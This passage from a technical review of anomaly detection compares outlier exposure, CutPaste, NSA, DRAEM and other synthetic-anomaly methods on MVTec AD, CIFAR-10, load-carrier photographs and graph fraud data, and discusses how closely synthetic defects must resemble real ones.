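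Neither paper reports the most direct test, which would be to remove relatives from the pool step by step and measure the AUC each time. Mirzaei and colleagues came closest. They took two existing detectors that use natural photographs as outliers and replaced those photographs with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, detection became notably worse, especially when an attacker had slightly altered the test images to fool the detector. Both detectors were trained to resist such attacks, so the size of the effect may be different for HSC and BCE.

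Mirzaei and colleagues attribute the drop to distance, since digits and noise lie further from CIFAR-10 than photographs do. They also prove that more distant outliers increase the error in their model with three clusters. But the error increases because the boundary sits halfway to the outliers, so moving them further away pushes it past the anomalies. The AUC formula above depends only on the direction of the outliers, not their distance. So the photographs may have been better outliers more because they differ from the normal class in the same ways as the anomalies than because they are closer to it.

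Differences in how the collections of normal images and outliers were made, such as compression or resizing, can't explain a high AUC on the one-vs-rest benchmarks. The normal test images and the anomalies in these benchmarks come from the same collection, so a detector that relied on such differences would have an AUC of about 50%.

Learning theory offers another explanation of why a few outliers can be enough. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares estimating the density of normal data with learning a boundary between normal data and labelled anomalies. Density estimation needs a great many samples when the data have many dimensions. For boundary learning, standard theory gives a sample size that grows with the complexity of the classifier and does not directly depend exponentially on the number of dimensions. But that theory assumes that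 the training and test data come from the same distribution, so it can explain the success of outlier exposure only as far as the pool resembles the anomalies. The argument about relatives depends on the same condition.

### Digits, clothing and mixed normal data

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, outliers improved the average AUC by at most about three points. The classical intuition also held much better on these datasets. HSC performed nearly as well with one outlier as with thousands, while BCE needed many to match HSC.

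The Fashion-MNIST averages hide large gains and losses on individual classes. With sandals as the normal class, HSC reached 90.5% and Deep SVDD 75.1%, but with bags, HSC reached only 78.3% and Deep SVDD 88.9%. BCE did seven or eight points worse than Deep SVDD on tops and ankle boots. The outliers were greyscale photographs of animals, plants and vehicles, which look nothing like a piece of clothing on a black background, so a network can reject them without learning what distinguishes a bag from a shirt.

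Outliers also helped less when the normal data covered many classes. On the leave-one-class-out benchmark for CIFAR-10, BCE reached 86.6% and HSC 84.8%, about ten points below their one-vs-rest results. On ImageNet-30, with 29 normal classes, both reached about 88%. Both methods also needed more outliers to reach these scores. Deep SVDD was at chance on ImageNet-30, at 49.7%, and barely above it on CIFAR-10.

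BCE was the best method on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-30 Deep SAD had a slightly higher average, 88.8%, and all the methods trained from scratch with outliers were within 0.6 points of each other. Liznerski and colleagues nevertheless call BCE the best method in this setting too. The hardest anomaly on CIFAR-10 was deer, at 77.0% for BCE. A likely reason is that the normal data included horses, which look similar.

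### Anomalies that random photographs do not resemble

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested outlier exposure on a classifier trained with labelled normal data. The researchers trained one network on CIFAR-10 alone and another on CIFAR-10 with natural photographs as outliers. The outliers improved detection on most test sets whose images showed new kinds of object. They did not help with handwritten digits, probably because digits differ so much from photographs. The researchers argue that the features that separate normal data from one set of outliers often do not separate it from another.

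They also found that the network trained with outliers was over 10% less accurate than the ordinary one at classifying images of the normal classes taken or processed under different conditions. A new lamp over the conveyor belt would be one such change. *BootOOD* (2025) cautions that even a carefully chosen outlier set may not match the fine distinctions a task requires, but it offers this as a reason for a competing method, not as a measured result.

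Outlier exposure works less well on textures. On the DTD texture dataset, BCE scored 73.3%, well above Deep SVDD's 56.8% but far below the results for everyday objects, and adding more outliers made little difference. The detectors trained on only 40 normal images per texture, which may partly explain the weaker results.

The clearest failure was on MVTec AD, the dataset of manufacturing defects. With all of the 22,000-class ImageNet as outliers, HSC reached 70.1% and BCE 66.1%, compared with 64.0% for Deep SVDD without outliers. The best method of the time, which used pretrained features, reached about 99%. The results for individual categories show where outliers helped and where they did not:

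| Category | Deep SVDD | HSC | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | 63.7% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Leather | 69.3% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Toothbrush | 52.9% | 88.3% | 66.9% |
| Bottle | 83.0% | 73.6% | 71.9% |
| Zipper | 70.8% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Screw | 49.5% | 41.9% | 62.0% |

The outliers greatly improved results for tiles, where a crack or a stain may well resemble features of ordinary photographs. In six of the 15 categories, however, HSC did worse than Deep SVDD. HSC did better than BCE in 11 categories, which agrees with the earlier finding that a compact region helps when outliers are uninformative. These results are averages of only two training runs, which sometimes differed widely. BCE's result for wood, for example, had a standard deviation of about 20 points.

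For screws, HSC's AUC was below chance. A photograph of a beach differs from one of a good screw in colour, layout and almost everything else, so a network can separate them without using details of the thread or head. Training therefore doesn't require it to detect scratches. Adding more random photographs doesn't change this, and on MVTec AD the number of outliers had almost no effect on the AUC.

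## What does a detector learn from anomalies made by CutPaste?

CutPaste alters only a small area of a normal photograph, so the detector can't rely on obvious differences like those between a screw and a random photograph from the web. With this method and no outside images, Li and colleagues reached a mean AUC of 95.2% on MVTec AD, whereas HSC with ImageNet photographs as outliers had reached 70.1%. For screws, the figures were 86.3% and 41.9%. The two detectors also compute their scores differently, so the choice of outliers may not explain the whole gap.

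### The algorithm

A program makes each synthetic anomaly in three steps:

1. Cut a rectangle from a normal image. Its area is 2% to 15% of the image, and one side can be up to about 3.3 times as long as the other.
2. Optionally, rotate the rectangle or jitter its pixel values, which means slightly changing its brightness, contrast and colours at random.
3. Paste it back into the image at a random location.

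A network g then learns to tell altered images from unaltered ones. Its loss is

E[ CE(g(x), 0) + CE(g(CP(x)), 1) ]

where x is a normal image, CP(x) is its altered copy, CE is the cross-entropy, and the labels 0 and 1 stand for "unaltered" and "altered". Li and colleagues also shift and recolour whole images at random, under both labels, so that the network learns to ignore such changes.

After training, they discard the classifier and keep the features f(x), a list of 512 numbers that the network computes just before its last few layers. They fit a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to the features of the normal training images. The anomaly score of a new image is

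s(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

This is a squared distance from the average normal image, adjusted for how much each feature usually varies. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently among good screws with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A screw that is off by 2 on the first feature scores (2/1)² = 4, while one that is off by only 0.5 on the second scores (0.5/0.1)² = 25.

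A Gaussian describes the features only crudely, but more flexible density estimates need more examples, and MVTec AD has as few as 60 training images in a category. Li and colleagues tried a mixture of Gaussians and saw no significant gain. The original method fits the density to the features, although Salehi and colleagues describe it as fitted to the classifier's confidence scores.

### Why discard the classifier?

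The classifier has learned to recognise pasted rectangles, which a bent screw does not contain. The Gaussian score, by contrast, increases with distance from the normal features in every direction, including directions where there are no altered images.

In *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*, Schlüter, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained a network to mark the pasted pixels in CutPaste images and used its output directly as the anomaly score. The mean AUC on MVTec AD was 84.5%, more than ten points below the two-stage method. On carpets, it was 53.1%, compared with 93.1% for the two-stage method. This suggests that how the anomaly score is computed matters a great deal, but they also changed the network and the distribution of patch sizes, so the scoring may not explain all of the difference.

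Pasted images therefore have a more limited role in CutPaste than outliers have in HSC or BCE. HSC and BCE learn the ratio between the densities of normal data and outliers and use it as the score. In CutPaste, the pasted images only influence which features the network learns. The Gaussian then measures the density of the normal data in that feature space, which amounts to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over it.

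### Scars and the three-way task

Many defects are much thinner than a pasted rectangle. Li and colleagues therefore made a second kind of anomaly, the "scar", a strip 2 to 16 pixels wide and 10 to 25 pixels long in a 256 by 256 pixel image. The program cuts the strip from the same image, tilts it by up to 45 degrees and pastes it elsewhere. An earlier technique used strips of random colour instead.

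Neither large patches nor scars were better in every category. Compared with large patches, scars raised the AUC from 67.9% to 94.6% on carpets and from 54.4% to 83.7% on screws, but lowered it from 87.1% to 78.8% on cables and from 93.4% to 85.8% on pills. To get the benefit of both, Li and colleagues trained a network to sort images into three classes: unaltered, altered with a large patch, and altered with a scar.

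The table gives the mean AUCs on MVTec AD for networks trained from scratch. All rows use the same Gaussian scoring, so they differ only in the training task. Cutout covers a rectangle with plain grey.

| Training task | Textures | Objects | All 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise Cutout | 64.9% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| Predict rotation | 62.3% | 78.6% | 73.1% |
| Recognise scars of random colour | 92.5% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
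| Recognise CutPaste patches | 91.7% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Recognise CutPaste scars | 95.7% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| Three-way CutPaste | 97.0% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

A network trained on both shapes under a single label scored 94.3%, so mixing the shapes and labelling them separately each account for about half of the gain over scars alone. Li and colleagues suggest that separate labels help because the two kinds of patch differ systematically in size, shape and angle. But the three-way network sometimes scored lower than the better of the two networks trained on a single shape. On cables it scored 80.6%, its worst result in any category.

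Rotation prediction reached only 35.8% on screws, which lie at random angles in these photographs.

The results do not depend on careful tuning. When Li and colleagues varied the learning rate, training length, jitter strength and maximum patch size, the mean AUC of the three-way method stayed between 94.6% and 95.5%. Averaging the scores of five networks raised the mean AUC to 96.1%.

CutPaste can also adapt a pretrained network. Features from EfficientNet-B4, a network trained on ImageNet, reached an AUC of 94.5% without further training and 96.6% after fine-tuning on the three-way task. When Li and colleagues took the features from a different layer, fine-tuning raised the AUC only from 96.8% to 97.1%. On screws, it lowered the AUC from 92.0% to 86.6%.

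### Finding where the defect is

To locate defects within an image, Li and colleagues first applied Grad-CAM to the whole-image detector. Grad-CAM is a general technique for highlighting the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. With it, the detector reached a pixel-level AUC of 88.3%.

The patch version works better, raising the pixel-level AUC to 96.0%. During training, a program crops a small square from each image and applies CutPaste inside it, so the network learns features for small areas. At test time, the detector moves a window across the image four pixels at a time and computes a Gaussian score at each position. It then smooths these scores into a map of the whole image.

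For objects that always lie in the same position, such as transistors, Li and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian at every location. This helps detect missing parts, because a patch of bare circuit board is normal in most of the picture but abnormal where a transistor should be. Screws and hazelnuts lie at random angles, so each category needs a single Gaussian for all locations.

### From grey rectangles to pasted patches

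Li and colleagues also compared different ways to fill the altered rectangle:

| What fills the altered area | Textures | Objects | All 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 64.9% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| Average pixel value | 65.5% | 78.1% | 73.9% |
| Random colour | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Recoloured patch ("confetti noise") | 80.1% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Patch from elsewhere in the image (CutPaste) | 91.7% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

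CutPaste argues that the harder tasks prevent the network from relying on trivial cues. A network can recognise a grey rectangle by looking for one shade repeated over a large area. Using a random colour removes the fixed shade, but the area is still perfectly uniform, and real surfaces almost never are. A pasted patch has real texture and realistic colours, so the network has to detect that it doesn't fit its surroundings, for example because a screw's thread stops at a straight edge or wood grain suddenly shifts. This requires features that represent how normal surfaces continue from one area to the next, and a crack or scratch disturbs the same continuity.

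Training on a trivial task failed badly on the screws. The AUC was 17.6% after training on grey rectangles and 11.3% after training on scars of random colour. A network that learned nothing would score about 50%, so these networks had learned something. Reversing the second detector's scores would give 88.7%, which means its features separated good screws from defective ones but put the good ones further from the average. However, we would need real defects to test on to know that the scores should be reversed.

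Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, however. Pasted patches are harder to recognise than grey rectangles, but they also look more like defects, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A harder task also isn't always better. In a texture such as carpet, one area looks much like another, so a pasted patch may be almost invisible, and training then labels a practically normal image as altered. Adding jitter makes the patch stand out and the task easier. On textures, the three-way method's AUC was 96.2% without jitter and 97.5% at the strongest jitter setting. The task has to be hard enough to rule out simple cues, but the alteration must remain visible.

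### Does the detector generalise?

The network was trained on no real defects, but it reached an AUC of 95.2% on MVTec AD, which contains 73 types of them. This is good evidence that it learned to detect more than pasted rectangles. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the real defects resemble CutPaste images, so the result alone does not establish how far what the network learned extends beyond them.

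Li and colleagues plotted the features of the three-way network with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The images with pasted patches and scars barely overlapped the real defects, but the defects were also separate from the normal images. Li and colleagues conclude that CutPaste imitates real defects imperfectly and that the network still generalises to them.

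The plot supports this only in part. Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so it can't show how far the pasted images are from the defects. Training also pushed the pasted images into separate groups, which may account for some of their separation from the defects, rather than a difference in appearance. The plot does show why the Gaussian score is useful. If a defect lies away from both the normal and the pasted images, its distance from the normal images still gives it a high score, however the classifier would have labeled it.

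Li and colleagues then tested the network on artificial defects with shapes it had never seen. They covered parts of normal images with digits, squares, ellipses and hearts. They filled the digits with a random colour, and the other shapes with either a random colour or a piece of a natural photograph. The average AUC was 98.3%, compared with 81.5% for a network trained on grey rectangles. The AUC was lowest for digits, at 96.1%, and at least 99% for every shape filled with a piece of a photograph.

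These test images have new outlines and contents, but they were made in the same way as the training anomalies, by covering part of a normal photograph with something that does not belong there. Each therefore has an abrupt border, which is the feature the network learned to find. Consistent with this, the network scored higher on these images, such as a heart stuck onto a pill, than on real manufacturing defects. However, a network does not always generalise even this far. The one trained on grey rectangles reached 90.6% on coloured squares but only 52.3% on digits.

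In the heatmaps, Li and colleagues found that the method had trouble with cables that lacked a component, flipped metal nuts, missing or misplaced transistors, and tiles stained with dye. A flipped nut is an intact nut seen from the wrong side, so it has no crack or seam. The method can still detect a defect that it fails to locate, and its image-level AUC for metal nuts was 99.3%. Specks in the background of screw images also caused trouble. They were not defects, but a speck interrupts a plain surface much as a small flaw does.

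### Anomalies as breaks in regularity

Rotation prediction trailed the three-way method by 22 points on MVTec AD, but it outperformed CutPaste on CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are objects of a different class. On the CIFAR-10 one-vs-rest benchmark, rotation prediction reached 91.3%, CutPaste 69.4% and Cutout 60.2%.

Both results follow from what each task requires. Rotation prediction depends on how an object's parts are arranged, and this arrangement differs between horses and trucks. A scratch on a bottle does not affect which way up the bottle is, so the network can predict rotation without representing the scratch. The CutPaste task requires detecting a misplaced rectangle that breaks the continuity of an image. Ordinary photographs of horses and trucks both lack such a break, so a network can do the CutPaste task well without representing the kind of object shown.

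CutPaste is based on the assumption that anomalies are local breaks in the regularity of normal data. Most of the image looks normal, but the content of one small area doesn't continue what surrounds it. This describes a scratch, a hole or a crack well, but it fits a washer among screws poorly because the washer is intact.

### Other assumptions about what a defect looks like

Other methods also alter normal images but are based on different assumptions about what defects look like. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues inserted coloured blobs, which they called confetti noise, because they considered natural photographs uninformative as outliers for subtle defects. This treats a defect as a spot of the wrong colour. Their detector, FCDD, uses the HSC loss, but its network outputs a coarse map instead of a single list of features. Each value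 in the map depends on only part of the image, so large values show where the defect is. With a partly pretrained network, FCDD reached a pixel-level AUC of 92% on MVTec AD. It scored 98% on leather, 97% on bottles and 81% on pills, its worst category.

Schlüter and colleagues objected to the sharp edges of CutPaste patches. They worried that a network would learn to detect the edges themselves, as many real flaws have none. Their method, Natural Synthetic Anomalies (NSA), takes a patch from a different normal image, resizes it and blends it in with Poisson image editing. This technique chooses the new pixel values f inside the area Ω to minimise

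∬ |∇f − v|² over Ω

on condition that f matches the surrounding image at the border. In the simplest version, v is the gradient of the pasted patch, meaning the differences between its neighbouring pixels. Suppose a row of the patch has brightness values 10, 10, 12, 10, 10 and the surrounding image has a brightness of 4. Plain pasting leaves a jump from 4 to 10 at each end. Poisson blending gives 4, 4, 6, 4, 4, so the bump in the middle survives but the jumps disappear.

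NSA is based on the assumption that a defect is plausible material of the wrong size or in the wrong place, without a visible seam. It can also imitate a missing part by blending background over the object. For objects on a plain background, the patch must overlap the object, since pasting empty background onto empty background changes nothing. The network learns to mark the altered pixels, with higher targets where brightness changes more. An image's score is the average of its pixel scores.

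NSA reached a mean image-level AUC of 97.2% on MVTec AD, compared with 84.5% for CutPaste patches in nearly the same setup. For screws, the figures were 90.2% and 65.5%. The difference was even larger on chest X-rays of men, where one version of NSA detected disease with an AUC of 93.4% and CutPaste reached 59.8%. One explanation is that many medical anomalies lack the sharp discontinuities of a crack or scratch, as *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation* observed in 2021.

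Schlüter and colleagues say that the settings for the size, number and location of patches define the distribution of synthetic anomalies, and they cite Zhang and colleagues' proof that no detector works for every distribution of anomalies. They kept the settings broad because they couldn't know the distribution of real anomalies. Even so, NSA sometimes missed very small defects. On the X-rays, it also flagged correctly placed medical tubes, which were rare in the healthy training images but were not signs of disease.

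Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*, were less concerned with realism. Their method, usually written DRAEM, takes a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise and applies a threshold to it, which leaves irregular blotches. It fills them with a texture from the DTD dataset and mixes the texture with the original image at a random opacity β between 0.1 and 1. Each pixel in a blotch becomes

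(1 − β) × original + β × texture

so a low β leaves only a faint trace. DRAEM assumes that a defect is a patch of foreign surface with an irregular outline, and that learning to detect faint ones will draw the boundary tightly around the normal data. One network learns to restore the original image. A second network receives the altered image together with the restored one and learns to mark the difference.

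DRAEM reached an AUC of 98.0% on MVTec AD, though unlike CutPaste and NSA it used outside images. Its results depended little on what the anomalies looked like. Replacing the textures with plain random colours lowered the AUC to 96.2%, and replacing the blotches with rectangles lowered it to 96.9%. When Li and colleagues filled rectangles with random colours instead of pasted patches, the AUC fell by almost 15 points. DRAEM was probably less sensitive because its second network can compare each image with a repaired version, so it relies less on memorising what the synthetic anomalies look like. Removing the restoring network lowered the AUC to 93.9%, which Zavrtanik and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the synthetic anomalies.

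Schlüter and colleagues argue that realism matters even for DRAEM. They note that plain colours made it much worse at locating defects, lowering its pixel-level AUPR from 68.4% to 56.5%. Like CutPaste, DRAEM had trouble with missing parts. On a transistor with a lead cut off, it marked only a small part of the gap, because the gap showed ordinary background.

Recent methods often leave the appearance of the defect to a generative model. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Anomaly Detection with Foundation-Model Synthesis and Wavelet-Domain Attention*, make each anomaly as follows:

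1. GPT-4, a language model, receives the name of the object and writes a description of a possible defect.
2. A segmentation model finds the object in a normal photograph, and a program places a random rectangle on it, with a tenth of the object's area.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints five versions of the described defect where the rectangle overlaps the object.
4. A program measures how much each version differs from the original photograph and keeps the one closest to a chosen amount of change, to avoid defects that are invisible or grotesque.

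This method assumes that real defects resemble those the language model can describe and the image generator can draw. It draws on more knowledge of objects than CutPaste, which only copies rectangles from one place to another, but it still alters a single small area, so it cannot produce an anomaly such as a flipped nut.

Generated defects can also be slow to make. *FLASH* (2026) estimates that NSA needs about 80 milliseconds per image, while AnoStyler, which generates defects from text descriptions, needs 54 seconds on the same hardware. Speed may be one reason the older methods are still in use. *Do Words Matter?* (2026), which studies detectors that combine images with text, makes a new synthetic anomaly every time it loads a normal image. It uses CutPaste as one of its alterations for medical scans, and NSA for photographs of manufactured objects.

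## How closely must made-up anomalies resemble real ones?

There are two explanations for why synthetic anomalies help a detector. The network may learn what a real scratch looks like from a synthetic one, in which case more realistic scratches would make a better detector. Or synthetic scratches may force the network to learn in detail how defect-free screws look, so that any departure from normal stands out. CutPaste's feature plot fits the second explanation better, because the pasted images barely overlapped the real defects.

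Which explanation applies should depend on how the detector computes its score. A classifier that learns the density ratio needs synthetic anomalies that lie roughly where the real ones do. A detector like CutPaste uses synthetic anomalies only to learn features, so they can be quite unlike real anomalies as long as the real ones look unusual in those features.

### Synthetic defects on worn boxes

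In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) tested both uses on photographs of small load carriers, the reusable boxes that factories use to move parts. Their dataset has 1,929 images of acceptable boxes and 1,156 of defective ones, in four classes. Acceptable boxes also show wear and discolouration, which makes the task harder than checking new products.

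Their main method for making synthetic defects adapts DRAEM's textured blotches to be more realistic. The blotches lie mainly on the box, not the background, and cover 1% to 3% of the image, as real defects do.

Each class of box had its own linear classifier, trained on features from a frozen pretrained network. Trained on acceptable boxes and synthetic defects, the classifiers had a mean AUC of 70% on real defects. The mean rose to 81% with 5% of the real defects in the training set, and to 88% with 10%.

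To measure how well the synthetic defects imitated the real ones, Wahyudi and colleagues compared the directions in which the two kinds move an image in feature space. Let d_real be the average features of real defective images minus the average features of good ones. Let d_syn be the average change in features when a program adds a synthetic defect to a good image. The angle between them is

θ = arccos [ d_syn · d_real / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖) ]

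Suppose there are only two features, and real defects shift them by (3, 1) while synthetic defects shift them by (1, 3). The fraction is then 6/10 and the angle is about 53°. An angle of 0° means both kinds of defect change the features in the same direction, and 90° means the changes are unrelated.

Even perfect imitations would not give exactly 0°, because real defects vary and the averages come from limited samples. Wahyudi and colleagues therefore also split the real defects into two halves and measured the angle between those. They repeated the tests on MVTec AD:

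| Test images | Angle, synthetic to real | Angle between halves of the real defects | AUC, synthetic defects only | AUC, 10% of real defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD textures | 42° | 15° | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| MVTec AD objects | 65° | 37° | 87% | 89% |
| Load carriers | 73° | 23° | 70% | 88% |

The classifier trained on synthetic defects had a lower AUC where the angle was wider. The pattern is clearer after subtracting the angle between the halves, which leaves 27° for textures, 28° for objects and 50° for the boxes. Synthetic defects were as good as real ones on textures, two points worse on objects and 18 points worse on the boxes.

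In the three-cluster model of Mirzaei and colleagues, the AUC depends on the angle between the training outliers and the test anomalies. The model can be used to estimate roughly how much the angle could explain. If 10% of the real defects were enough to point the classifier in exactly the right direction, its AUC of 88% would mean that the anomalies lie about 1.66 standard deviations from the normal data. A classifier pointing 73° away would then have an AUC of about 63%, which is not far from the measured 70%.

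This supports the imitation view for classifiers, but there are only three groups of images, and they differ in more than the angle. The angle also compares only averages. If dents and stains shift the features in different directions, synthetic defects could imitate the dents well and the stains badly, and a single angle would not show it. Wahyudi and colleagues call the angle only a possible reason for the poor transfer.

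### The same noise in other detectors

Three other methods did much better on the boxes, with AUCs between 87% and 90%, even though they trained on good images and no real defects. All three used Perlin noise to decide where to put synthetic defects. One was DRAEM itself. The other two alter an image's features instead of its pixels. SuperSimpleNet adds random noise to the features, and DSR replaces some of the feature codes. When Wahyudi and colleagues gave the linear classifier DRAEM's synthetic defects as labelled examples, its AUC was only 65%.

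DRAEM's synthetic defects were no more realistic than the classifier's, so unrealistic defects alone cannot explain the classifier's low score. DRAEM can also compare each image with its restored version, whereas the classifier learns what counts as a defect only from its labelled examples. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since DRAEM also trains its own networks while the classifier uses frozen features.

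The choice of noise mattered little. Wahyudi and colleagues tried ten patterns, including checkerboards and isolated black and white pixels. SuperSimpleNet stayed between 87% and 89% with all of them. DRAEM's results varied more, but no pattern gave reliably different results from Perlin noise.

Their more realistic recipe didn't help these methods either. DRAEM reached 87% with it and DSR 81%, neither reliably different from the result with Perlin noise, and SuperSimpleNet fell to 42% because the blotches were too small for it. Wahyudi and colleagues conclude that synthetic defects in these methods apparently only have to differ from good samples. They leave open whether realistic defects would help, because none of their recipes produced defects that closely resembled real ones.

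### What one real defect of each type adds

An image generator can make more convincing defects than random noise can, but these do not always transfer well either. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to add defects to normal photographs. In each prompt, they named the object and a type of defect, and asked the model to keep the camera angle and lighting the same.

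A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts a person can read, such as "surface discontinuity" or "dark interior", and then computes an anomaly score from those predictions alone. On the metal nuts in MVTec AD, one such model trained on normal images and synthetic defects reached an AUC of only 66%. In a t-SNE plot of the predicted concepts, the synthetic defects formed a tight group away from the normal images, but most of the real defects lay among the normal images.

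Adding one real example of each defect type raised the AUC on metal nuts to 84%. On hazelnuts, the synthetic and real defects already overlapped, and the concepts transferred well. Across MVTec AD, adding about five real defects per category raised the mean AUC from 81% to 87%.

The detector also has a second branch, which is a network trained to reproduce the first network's features on normal images only. Where it fails to reproduce them, the image is probably anomalous. The mean AUCs of the two branches show which part of the detector needed the real examples:

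| Training anomalies | Concept branch | Branch trained on normal images | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 77% | 90% | 81% |
| Synthetic, plus one real example per type | 85% | 91% | 87% |
| All available real anomalies | 97% | 96% | 96% |

With only synthetic anomalies, the branch that learned the features of normal images scored 13 points higher than the branch that learned synthetic defects as labelled examples. The few real examples barely changed the first branch's score and mostly helped the second. The gap between the branches is consistent with the results on the boxes, and with CutPaste's Gaussian score outperforming a network that scores images by how altered they look.

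### Synthetic fraud in networks of accounts

In *Learning Feature Encoder with Synthetic Anomalies for Weakly Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue openly for the sensitivity view. They compare synthetic anomalies to the labelled photographs in ImageNet, which teach a network features that are useful for other tasks. Their data are graphs, in which each node might be an account or a review and each edge a link between two of them. A program alters randomly chosen nodes in five ways:

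- It adds an unusually large number of random links to a node.
- It links a node to the most dissimilar of 4,096 randomly sampled nodes.
- It replaces all of a node's links with the same number of random ones.
- It replaces a node's features with those of a very dissimilar node.
- It shifts a few features by three to five standard deviations.

One shared network learns to recognise these alterations, with a separate small classifier for each. After this warm-up, the shared network keeps training on the same task while another classifier learns to detect real anomalies from 30 labelled examples. This classifier never trains on the synthetic anomalies, so they affect it only through the features it receives from the shared network.

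Adding synthetic anomalies raised the network's AUC on all five datasets, by amounts ranging from 1.3 points on financial accounts to 3.3 points on Yelp reviews. On Amazon reviewers, the AUC rose from 93.7% to 96.9%. In a t-SNE plot of the features after the warm-up, the five kinds of synthetic anomaly and the real anomalies occupied different regions. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the network learned to be sensitive to disturbances rather than to recognise copies of real fraud.

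The experiment is less clear-cut than that because the detector also saw 30 real anomalies, which could teach it which disturbances matter. Zhou and colleagues also chose the five alterations after reviewing the kinds of abnormal behaviour known from earlier work. For example, adding many links to a node represents a bot that connects to as many accounts as possible. The synthetic anomalies therefore reflect some of what was already known about real ones, even if they look different in the plot.

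The comparisons with other feature-learning tasks are stronger evidence that purpose-built anomalies help. Replacing the synthetic-anomaly task with an autoencoder gave smaller gains or none, and a contrastive method did worse than the baseline on four of the five datasets. Using a variety of alterations also helped. Removing any one of the five lowered the AUC, by 1.6% on average, though the detector still did better than with no synthetic anomalies.

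In *Is Real-World Training Data Necessary for Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the whole training set synthetic. Their generator combines four kinds of network structure, three kinds of features and several patterns of anomaly, and a difficulty setting controls how well the anomalies blend in. Existing detectors trained on this data did about as well on real graphs as those trained on real data, and sometimes slightly better.

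Generating more graphs did not improve the existing detectors much further. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models had become the bottleneck and designed a larger one, which beat all the others on 14 real datasets. Synthetic graphs can therefore replace real ones in training, but the detector still uses a small set of labelled nodes from each new graph to determine what a given pattern means there.

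### Realism or variety?

In *Synthesis4AD*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute their results to the realism of their synthetic defects. They work with 3D scans of objects, stored as clouds of points, and criticize earlier synthetic defects as toy-like bumps, dents and scratches. Their program can also bend an object by rotating the part on one side of a plane, crack it by removing a thin, irregular band of points, or deform an irregular patch of its surface. A multimodal language model reads information about the product and chooses the type, location and size of each defect.

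They tested the new defects in an existing detector, R3D-AD, without changing the rest of it. The mean AUC for whole objects rose from 66.6% to 75.2% on the Real3D-AD benchmark and from 68.2% to 81.0% on MulSen-AD. The new defects were more varied as well as more realistic, so the comparison does not show which property was responsible for the gains.

Their own detector gives some evidence about variety, because they trained it on different selections of defects:

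| Synthetic defects in training | Real3D-AD | MulSen-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps, dents, holes and scratches | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| Bends and cracks | 73.3% | 80.8% |
| Free-form deformations | 77.6% | 84.6% |
| All of these | 80.9% | 89.6% |

Bends and cracks are real kinds of damage that the simpler methods could not make, but training on them alone gave the lowest scores. Training on all the defects together gave the highest, so variety seems to explain at least part of the improvement.

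Sun and colleagues also present a t-SNE plot in which their synthetic defects lie closer to real ones than those from two earlier methods, but they computed the features with a network trained on their own synthetic defects. A network trained on another method's defects might arrange the same scans differently, so the plot is weak evidence of realism.

Their detector scores a scan by its distance from normal features, as CutPaste does, yet changing the synthetic defects shifted its AUC by several points. This is evidence against the strongest form of the sensitivity view, that training on any alteration makes a network sensitive to every departure from normal. CutPaste's low score on CIFAR-10 is also evidence against it, since the anomalies there are intact objects of another class. A network seems to become sensitive to the kinds of change it trains on and to others that disturb the same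 features. The synthetic anomalies need not copy real defects exactly, but someone still has to choose the right kind of change.

### Choosing the alteration as hidden supervision

Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, studied the choice of augmentation across 420 detection tasks. An augmentation is an alteration such as a rotation, a blur or a CutPaste patch, and a hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses rather than one the network learns. They argue that self-supervised detectors succeed when the augmentation resembles the process that produces the test anomalies, a condition they call alignment.

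In 60 of the tasks, the test anomalies were normal images with a known alteration, which allowed exact control of the alignment. Each of the other 360 tasks used one of 40 normal classes, with another class of object as the anomalies. The experiments used three detectors: an autoencoder that restores altered images, a network that predicts which transformation a program applied, and Deep SAD with altered images in place of known anomalies.

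In one example, the test anomalies were flipped images. A detector trained with flips as its synthetic anomalies had an AUC of 98%, while one trained with Cutout had an AUC of 67%.

The wrong augmentation can make detection worse than using none. Yoo and colleagues compared 13 augmentations in the restoring autoencoder with an ordinary autoencoder, using images with a covered rectangle as the test anomalies. Only Cutout, CutPaste patches and CutPaste scars clearly improved the AUC, and most of the other ten lowered it. When the anomalies had inverted colours, colour changes helped Deep SAD, as expected from alignment. Flips and rotations also helped somewhat, although they do not change colour, so alignment does not explain every result.

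Training on synthetic anomalies can also improve average detection while making particular anomalies harder to detect. With airplanes as the normal class and rotated airplanes as synthetic anomalies, Deep SAD detected birds, frogs and deer better than Deep SVDD, which used no synthetic anomalies. But Deep SAD was worse at detecting automobiles and trucks, which had been among the easier anomalies for Deep SVDD.

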